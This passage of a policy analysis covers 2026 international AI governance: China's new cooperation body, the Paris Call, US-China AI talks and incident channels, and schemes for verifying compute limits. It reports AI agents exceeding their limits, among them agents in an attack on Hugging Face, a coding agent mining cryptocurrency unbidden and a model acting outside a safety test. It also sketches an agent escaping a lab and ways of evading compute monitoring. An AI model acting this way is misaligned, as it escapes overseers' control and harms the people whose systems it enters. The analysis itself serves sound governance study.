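Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that these UN efforts can't produce binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. In July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). On 23 November he asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).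 President Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### The Shanghai organisation

Guterres made his July remarks at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing proposed and hosts. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). Vietnam, Iran, Togo, Sudan and Brunei signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

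Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. That judgement now looks outdated given the signatures, though the 38 signatories make up only about a fifth of the UN's members.

Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement lists aims that include wider access to AI, a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing it and joint work on its risks. The organisation is to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, train people, and align national rules and technical standards. The agreement covers only civilian AI, like most of the European and UN texts. None of the functions Magliveras lists would require members to test models or report incidents.

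The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The council, in which every member sits, tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. Magliveras warns that with only three members a single vote could carry a decision, although the other member present would have to abstain.

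Joining brings some practical benefits. China's draft export controls would make exports to members easier. Xi Jinping has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years (Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*). That is a thousand places a year for most of the world, so the offer alone can't explain much about why countries join.

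*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, collects three experts' views. One of them, Veronika Blablová, thinks the organisation mostly repackages activities China was already carrying out with individual countries. She expects it to give Beijing a steady group of supporters for its positions at the UN and more customers for Chinese AI. She also sees a possible safety benefit, because the organisation could encourage better testing as Chinese models spread. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into misbehaving than comparable Western ones.

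### China's offer by the same test

Beijing presents the organisation as an answer to Western monopolies and exclusion, but China only partly follows the principle of openness it recommends. Its companies give away powerful models, which benefits anyone who can't pay for American ones. However, three months after signing an agreement that promised a non-discriminatory environment, China drafted export rules that would favour fellow members. It might answer that any country can join, which is a reasonable defence as long as the council doesn't reject applicants for political reasons.

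China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for everyone to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. If Anthropic's report on Chinese security users is accurate, Chinese officials went against this when they planned operations against dissidents in Canada.

Chinese models can also carry Beijing's political rules abroad. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese standard under which developers sample 4,000 items from a source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. Users can remove filters from a finished model fairly easily, but they can't add what the model never learned without training it further.

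*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a local-language chatbot that developers in Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen. A study found that it repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Nobody forced the developers to use Qwen, and they could have retrained it. Still, a country that adopts such a model to escape American control may be accepting Chinese influence that is harder to notice.

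China has promised little on individual rights. Wang finds that its 2025 action plan for global AI governance mentions privacy and data security but not freedom of expression or access to information. She also criticises China for not signing the Council of Europe's AI convention. China doesn't ask others to sign the convention, so not signing it isn't a double standard. It isn't very revealing either, because Magliveras reports that no state had ratified the convention by August 2026.

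The charge that China applies a double standard is much stronger on minorities. In 2025, China and the other BRICS countries called for AI that respects linguistic, cultural and ethnic diversity and avoids discrimination. Wang cites an Australian study which found that China was using language models in minority languages to extend its surveillance of ethnic minorities. Beijing would say that it is preventing terrorism and separatism. But it surely wouldn't accept the same excuse from a Western government that used AI to watch its Chinese minority, as consistency would require.

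American critics of the organisation have mixed motives too. Wong and Fedasiuk object to Chinese censorship, but they also worry that American companies will lose sales. If other countries copied China's rules, Chinese models would already comply, while American developers would have to build a special version, leave the market or accept censorship. This is another case of raising rivals' costs, with Chinese companies benefiting. The concern is legitimate, but an Indonesian minister may notice that it is largely about American market share.

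### The Paris Call

France tried working with a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. The signers promised mechanisms for shutting models down, alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the document lacked teeth.

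After talks with around 50 participants, President Macron set out priorities that went further: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026)). The words "where appropriate" leave a company considerable room to decide that an assessment isn't needed.

Mistral's signature is mildly reassuring. France opposed binding rules in 2023 when they threatened the company, but it is at least asking its own developer to make the same promises as American developers. However, the promises are so loose that an insincere company could have signed as easily as a sincere one. How quickly a signatory reports an embarrassing incident will be better evidence of its sincerity.

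The absences are hard to interpret. The Trump administration had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025 and opposes international AI rules in general, so it probably didn't stay away because of anything France had done. China may have disliked a Western initiative that competed with its own. Either government could have stayed away because it saw nothing to gain, even if it believed the signers were sincere.

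### Mistrust or a good price

Similarly, a developing country's choice of Chinese technology may not reflect distrust of the United States. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes governments from Nairobi to Jakarta that treat AI as a practical tool for growth and public services. Such a government would be tempted by a free model even if it fully trusted American motives. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, says cost and access matter more in these markets than small gains in performance.

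Wong and Fedasiuk count more than $22 billion of Chinese digital infrastructure projects in 106 countries since 2017. Many of those countries were buying Chinese networks years before anyone proposed an AI safety rule that they could resent. Once the equipment is in place, adding a Chinese model is convenient.

There are also some signs of mistrust. Blablová thinks that rapid changes in American policy, including the brief restrictions on Anthropic's models, could make China look like the more predictable partner. A customer with this worry doubts that the United States will keep supplying the technology, but may still believe that American safety concerns are sincere. Pakistan came closer to doubting their sincerity when it warned about "denial of technology". But Pakistan is a close partner of China and a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, so it had reasons to say this whether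 or not it believed it.

Wang reports that Washington plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to help countries adopt American models. The two explanations predict different behaviour if an American model is as cheap and as easy to adapt as a Chinese one. A ministry that cared mainly about cost would then have little reason to prefer the Chinese model. A ministry that still turned the American model down might be worried about losing access or about Washington's motives, and its response to a contract that guaranteed access would help show which.

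## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

A developing country can choose between American and Chinese AI, but a rule against cross-border harm would achieve little unless both the US and Chinese governments followed it. The two governments have discussed AI on and off since 2024. They have produced a short statement about nuclear weapons, a formal dialogue, a channel for AI incidents, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

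Commentators often blame these modest results on a trust deficit, meaning that a state is not confident enough that the other side will keep an agreement to risk making one. Mistrust did shape the talks, but the two governments also want different things, and both have trouble deciding who should negotiate.

### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) says those talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to focus on technical matters, while the Chinese wanted a broader discussion.

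The choice of delegates may have contributed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China sent the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania. The United States wanted technical talks, but its team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, which Asia Society also describes as generalist channels without the ability to evaluate advanced models.

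In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* attributes it to unofficial, stop-and-start talks that people outside government kept going under presidents of both American parties, and to some quiet and politically risky diplomacy. China had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear posture, so even a short statement was a change from its usual practice.

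The Lima statement came two years after the first big chip controls, when neither government trusted the other much, but it required little trust. Neither is likely to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither gave anything up by agreeing, and an insincere state could have agreed as readily as a sincere one. The statement has no means of verification. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the AI systems that might warn of an attack and advise the people who decide.

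The Geneva channel lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the White House, and China had little to do with it. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to the channel being run by diplomats and White House staff, who change with each administration. An agency with permanent technical staff might have maintained the contacts.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Asia Society notes that Washington issued no parallel statement, and takes this as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared. The White House may also not have wanted to publicize talks about restraining AI.

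By July, US and Chinese officials had agreed to hold talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Americans hoped for at least one round devoted to AI. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate.

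*U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes a three-part agenda: joint monitoring of AI cyberattacks, a proposal for laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share threat data, and the American complaint about distillation. Khalid thought the complaint could ruin the meeting because it was a grievance rather than a problem for both governments, like the other two items. A state broadcaster's commentary account published China's conditions, which were procedural and included agreeing on definitions.

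The weeks before the summit went badly:

| September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with their government's knowledge |
| 10th | Anthropic publishes its report on Chinese military and security users of Claude |
| 12th | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown and for tighter limits on China. Trump later rejects the slowdown |
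| 13th | China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warns that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons |
| 20th | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discuss AI in New York, along with trade |
| 24th | Trump writes that he wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| 25th–26th | Both governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel |

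After many delays, officials dropped the separate round on AI and added the subject to the trade negotiations on the 20th. The Economist dates the loss of "bolder hopes" to the accusations of the 8th. That is plausible, but the talks were already running late, and a meeting that covered both tariffs and AI would probably have achieved little on AI even if relations had been good.

Bessent told reporters after the meeting that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that he gave no details. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg recounts, although their diplomats had met in Geneva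 two years earlier.

### The incident channel

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese record of the summit, covers AI in its seventh item. That item provides for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted alongside the Chinese one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

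*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence." The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two governments had evidently not agreed on a single text, though the difference in wording hardly matters in itself.

The Chinese list does not include the joint working group that the Americans wanted. It also does not mention renewing the nuclear statement, though The Economist had thought a renewal possible. The two armed forces did agree to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

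Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, would like designated contacts, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents. These would help officials establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

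If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials who already expect American cyberattacks might well mistake the intrusion for one. A prompt message from Washington saying it had not ordered the intrusion could prevent a dangerous response. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it without evidence, such as the developer's record of what the agent did.

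The US government also can't report breaches it doesn't know about, and OpenAI may not have noticed the Medicare breach for weeks. Lim and Kok see the absence of private companies as a gap in the plan.

Earlier communication lines between the two countries have a poor record. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would be easy to set up but that the governments might not use it effectively.

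### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address security risks together (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026)). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

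The next day, Bessent gave CNBC a much more specific version. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

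Xi may have repeated his general position on human control, which Bessent understood as a commitment about weapons. Or the leaders may have agreed, and one side preferred not to put the agreement in writing. Bessent also had an obvious interest in showing a result from the talks. If a Chinese official confirmed his wording, that would resolve most of the uncertainty.

His two sentences also set different limits, since the first covers any military decision and the second covers only major actions. The Russian drone strike that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July would break the first rule if choosing a type of target in advance doesn't count as human involvement, but few people would call it a major military action. Like earlier promises of human control, the word "involved" is also vague about how carefully a person must check. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans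 in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the one in Lima, but it is less secure because it has no common text. It could lower trust later. If China fielded a weapon that chose its own targets, American officials might accuse it of breaking a promise that Chinese officials believed they had never made.

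Trump and Xi were friendly in public. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports hand-holding and a brief hug, but also that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improvement in relations.

### What Chinese officials suspect

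Chinese officials worry that Americans use AI safety as a pretext for preserving their lead. The Economist adds that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind. That resistance can't be a response to any particular American double standard on AI, though US chip controls, and the decision to allow chip sales for a fee, have given China more reason to resist.

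The Economist estimates China's computing power at one-seventh of America's, so the two governments would see a mutual freeze very differently. China has often asked the United States to ease chip controls as a condition for any talks on AI.

The Chinese government also regards the United States as the main source of AI danger. Khalid gives one reason, citing a report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working at the agency. He argues that Washington can't expect China to give up abilities that American agencies are already putting to use. Asking for that would be a clear double standard, but the agenda he describes was to monitor attacks jointly, which would apply to both countries.

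After Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation, China's commerce ministry said such proposals reflected double standards and AI hegemonism, according to Tsinghua University. Some Chinese commentators doubted that Washington wanted talks for safety reasons. Asia Times reports that some of them, along with state media, thought the Trump administration had asked for the dialogue because it feared losing the AI race.

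### What American officials suspect

American officials doubt that the Chinese delegates they meet have the authority to negotiate. Veterans of earlier talks told The Economist that it is hard to get counterparts who can do more than repeat prepared points. Seth Center, who led the American team in 2024, says China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so the Americans also struggle to work out which one to talk to.

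This complaint is about competence as much as honesty. A delegate without instructions can't commit the state to anything, however trustworthy the state is. A proper mandate from Xi would solve that problem, but reassurance wouldn't.

Academics and retired officials from both countries hold unofficial meetings, known as track-two dialogues. China wants more of these, and participants say they build understanding and prepare the way for formal talks. American officials are sceptical and allege that China sends spies to the meetings, which makes this dispute directly about trust.

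Some Americans also see an intelligence benefit in talking. At an event in July, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue shows the United States where China is going with AI. She warned against losing the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Learning from what a delegate says openly is different from sending an intelligence officer disguised as a professor, but a Chinese official who read her remarks could reasonably become more guarded with Americans.

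Suspicion also obstructs the kind of technical exchange that the Americans asked for in Geneva. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say they cannot properly assess the safety of AI systems without access to them. This is scientifically sensible, but in Washington it can easily sound like a request for American technology.

### Why the results are thin

Bureaucracy explains part of it. Asia Society argues that in both countries authority lies mostly with people who can't test an advanced model, rather than with those who can. The American institute that evaluates models has no power over their release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because of a previous job at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the institute to pause publication of its evaluations. China's foreign ministry can't direct the regulators, planners and soldiers whose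 work an agreement would affect. China's nearest counterpart to the American institute is a network of research bodies that doesn't itself test models.

In September, the two main negotiators were a treasury secretary and a vice-premier in charge of finance and trade. Asia Society had warned that support from leaders without suitable institutions produces "a channel, not a process", which fairly describes what the negotiators achieved. It also says that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, so the lack of institutions is only part of its explanation. Governments can also create institutions when they want to. The same Chinese list, for example, endorses a new Board of Trade, along with a reciprocal tariff reduction covering 30 billion dollars.

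Mistrust alone does not easily explain the difficulty on AI, because the same two governments reached that detailed tariff deal in the same week. Customs officers can see whether the other side has cut a tariff, and a government can restore its own tariff if the other cheats. A promise about training AI models cannot be checked or enforced in these ways, which may explain the difference.

Domestic politics accounts for some of the American inconsistency. Two days after his UN speech against global control of AI, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), while his government was preparing an agreement with China on incidents. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A president who has told voters that the race is what matters has good reason not to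 mention a limit on AI in public. This helps explain the American silence in May, and perhaps the missing text in November, but it doesn't explain China's caution.

For the larger proposals, conflict of interest seems a better explanation than mistrust. When Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, he didn't argue that China would cheat. He said the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes that would rather race even if he were certain that the other side would restrain itself. These are the exploiter's payoffs in the assurance game, and nothing that China did to reassure him would change the choice. (He may not mean it so literally, and a serious accident could change his mind.)

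A rough way to tell whether China's demand for chips came mainly from a need for computing power or from suspicion of American motives is to see whether it weakened as Chinese models improved. Demand based mainly on suspicion should have lasted as long as the suspicion did. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Economist that China may no longer need to link AI talks to chip supplies, since its laboratories have released a series of impressive models. The suspicion had not gone away, so this favours the explanation based on need. But it is only one adviser's opinion, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were still among Xi's main requests at the September summit.

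Mistrust is least able to explain why the two sides agreed on anything. They announced the incident channel less than three weeks after American agencies had publicly accused Chinese companies of campaigns resembling theft and implicated the Chinese government. Sun told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism doesn't require mutual trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. China-US Focus similarly calls strategic trust on AI unrealistic, but thinks limited cooperation on particular risks is feasible because an AI system that gets out of control could harm both countries.

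The United States and China have both had warnings about the risks of AI. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, and a Chinese internet regulator later spoke of "extreme loss of control". In China, an Alibaba coding agent mined cryptocurrency without being instructed to. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, among the models that have acted outside the intended limits of a safety test.

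So mistrust seems to have limited how much the US and China would commit to, without preventing agreement altogether. The nuclear statement and the incident channel carry almost no risk for either side if the other is insincere. A working group with access to real test results would have carried more risk, and they didn't create one. But two states with opposed interests might have stopped at the same point even if they trusted each other completely, so it's impossible to tell from this pattern alone how much of the failure mistrust caused.

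In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

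Officials who read that in Qiushi can't easily dismiss extreme AI risk as an American invention, although they can still believe that Americans exploit it. A column in Jewish World Review makes the same distinction, arguing that China already takes the risks seriously and that the difficulty is persuading its officials that AI safety isn't just a way of holding China back. American readers have some reason to take the essay more seriously than a summit speech, because the party uses Qiushi to tell its own members what to think. But they also have reason for caution, since Chinese laboratories are still trying to build superintelligence as eagerly as American ones. A Chinese rule that slowed those laboratories would be much stronger evidence that Beijing believes what Qiushi printed.

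## Ways to agree on rules when trust is low

The United States and China have so far agreed on AI only where neither would lose much if the other were insincere. Five kinds of arrangement could help governments agree on more: reporting incidents to each other, testing domestic and foreign models by the same standard, monitoring chips and data centres, restraining themselves first, and trading technology or money for compliance. Some would increase a government's trust in its rival, and others would let it cooperate with less trust.

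### Incident notification

A state's report of its own accident is fairly good evidence of sincerity if the victim hadn't noticed the accident, but almost worthless if the victim already knew. An honest state risks embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits by reporting. An insincere state would also have to reveal operations it wanted to hide, so it will probably report only its minor accidents.

Victims can look for that pattern. Suppose Chinese defenders find 20 intrusions by American AI agents in a year without any help, and Washington had already reported 18 of them. They could then estimate that Washington reports about 90% of all such intrusions, including those they missed. (The estimate is too generous if the intrusions that are easiest to find are also the ones Washington is most willing to report.)

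Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the planned US–China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two governments still have to decide what "serious" means. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. It criticises the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's frontier AI law, because most of the reporting duties in both begin only after confirmed harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

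A developer can often see a dangerous event but not the resulting harm, which happens on someone else's computers. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose immediate reporting of a few events, including a developer's loss of control over its model. The World Health Organization's rules treat smallpox this way, requiring a report after a single case. Gomez and colleagues also argue that reporting should be compulsory, because developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least reason to share it. Ten cases is a small sample, and other assessors might have sorted them differently.

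### A rule for an AI agent that crosses a border

Governments adopted a notification treaty for nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. The treaty's text (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986) has most of the parts an AI rule would need.

**Trigger.** The nuclear treaty applies to a release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The government that had the accident judges this first, and it has an incentive to play down the danger. An AI rule could instead apply whenever an agent developed or run in one country enters a computer system in another without permission. Nobody would have to assess the damage or establish intent. A government might prefer to reuse an existing cyber or banking hotline, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty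 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns that a reused channel keeps its original trigger. An AI incident with no data breach, outage or suspicious payment might then create no duty to report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and up to fifteen to report serious harm to health or property (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). India requires some AI-assisted attacks to be reported within six hours. A reporting deadline for agents could require a short first notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full one within five days. Developers would also have to review each agent's records within a week of its run. If this rule had covered the Medicare breach, and the review had caught it, Services Australia would have heard after about eight days instead of 83.

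The notice would give the times of entry, the network addresses the agent used, the files it read or changed, whether it or any copy is still running, and what the developer has done to stop it. It would go to the affected organisation and to a government contact point at the same time. The nuclear treaty requires contact points to be available at all times.

To protect its secrets, the developer would send a hash of its logs without having to hand over the full logs, the model or its training methods. A hash is a short string computed from the logs. It reveals nothing about their contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the logs. A cleared examiner could later check the original logs against the hash. The rule could also adopt the EU code's principle that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*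 (2025)).

| Part of the rule | What still works if neither side trusts the other | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The victim can confirm the entry on its own server | Nobody reports deliberate espionage |
| Deadline | The victim's records show when the agent entered | Outsiders can't tell when the developer found out |
| Contents | The victim can match addresses, times and changed files with its own logs | A claim that nobody ordered the intrusion |
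| Secrets | The hash exposes any later change to the logs | It can't show that the logs were honest to begin with, and both sides must accept the examiner |

The remaining information is enough to be useful. A hospital that receives only a time and an address can disconnect the right machine, whether or not it believes the explanation.

### The same test for domestic and foreign models

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Comparing methods reveals little about a government's motives, but a common test reveals more if the government applies it to its own companies and accepts the result when one fails.

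For a sincere state, the main drawbacks are the testing and some delayed releases. A protectionist state would lose more, because it could no longer keep out a foreign model that had passed. It could still cheat by pressing for thresholds that its own models happen to meet, letting its developers train on the test questions, or submitting a tamer version of a model than the one on sale.

MacCarthy's proposal for a neutral certifying body would solve part of this problem, but two rivals may not agree on who is neutral. Instead, an American and a Chinese laboratory could each run the agreed tests on every model, and both would have to sign each certificate. Neither country could then approve its own models alone. But either could block all of its rival's models, so a laboratory that refused to sign would have to name the test the model failed and let a third country's institute repeat it.

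Each laboratory could write half of the test questions and publish only a hash of them in advance. Developers then couldn't train on the other side's half, and neither laboratory could change its questions after seeing which models did well. This would work better for tests of ordinary reliability than for tests related to biological weapons, where neither government would want the other to read its questions.

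### Monitoring chips and data centres

Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements to check compliance. For example, the 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not another that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Most proposals therefore call for monitoring the hardware.

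Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals and divide the work into three tasks: watching the chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are feasible because inspectors can switch off a declared site as a last resort, and production of new chips depends on very few companies. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

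Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the site gets smaller:

| Size of site, in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of constant demand, and cooling towers that look odd on a small building |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

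One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip detection limit rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they can't rule out that a state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search.

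A hidden site of 1,000 chips could break the strictest of the eight proposals, which limits training to 10²⁴ operations. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site would reach that limit in about a month. It would need about 80 years to reach a limit of 10²⁷. A looser agreement is therefore easier to verify, but it also permits more dangerous models, and better algorithms will keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires.

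For declared sites, the newest designs are meant to show that the operator isn't cheating without revealing what it is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the foreign verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. The gateway also scrambles the timing of messages and the unused parts of their headers, because an operator could hide data there.

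Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the original data in a secure facility that checks it. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one in $k$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching the operator, regardless of how much traffic there is. If only one in ten thousand is false, the chance drops to 27%.

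The design suits rivals because each relies only on its own equipment and the splitter, so neither has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far they have published only a design. The device would stop results from leaving the building by cable but wouldn't prevent secret work inside, so inspectors would still have to watch the doors. Rerunning an AI computation so that it matches the original exactly is also an unsolved problem.

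The design does not cover undeclared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a cheater with a small secret site would still want to use the large monitored sites, because they hold most of the computing power. Inspectors could therefore check the monitored sites for unfamiliar training methods developed in secret. They could not catch a state that both developed and used its methods at hidden sites.

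*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a cruder option for states that don't trust the monitoring. They can switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This is convincing but very expensive, since the chips can't do useful work either. A sincere state loses its commercial AI services, while a state that cheats with a secret site loses less. Research on trustworthy monitoring is therefore worth a good deal of money.

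### Restraint that others can see

A government can also restrain itself before anyone else agrees to. This is credible evidence of good intentions if it gives up something that an aggressive state would badly want to keep. But rivals may exploit its restraint, and an insincere government can renounce a capability it never wanted or secretly continue what it promised to stop.

Rules for a country's own armed forces would be especially informative, because nearly all existing AI rules leave armies out. Suppose Britain required an independent body to test any model that ranks targets, and required the army to record who approved each strike and how long that person spent on the decision. An army that followed these rules would lose some time and flexibility, while one that let the software decide would have to falsify records across many units and could be exposed by a defector or a leaked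 file.

Foreign governments couldn't read the records, but they could see whether the inspecting body had a budget and legal powers, and whether it ever published a finding that embarrassed the defence ministry, which a sham inspectorate would be unlikely to do.

A smaller step would be for an AI treaty to let states report accidents involving military systems without requiring them to. The nuclear accident treaty's list of facilities doesn't mention weapons, but Article 3 lets members report accidents that fall outside the list. A voluntary report would be stronger evidence of good faith than a compulsory one.

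### Technology or money in return for compliance

When a state is offered something it wants in exchange for safety measures, its response shows how much it objects to them. A government that wants chips for hospitals and universities can usually accept inspectors. A government that wants chips for a weapons programme has much more to lose from inspections, so it will probably refuse them or try to limit where inspectors go.

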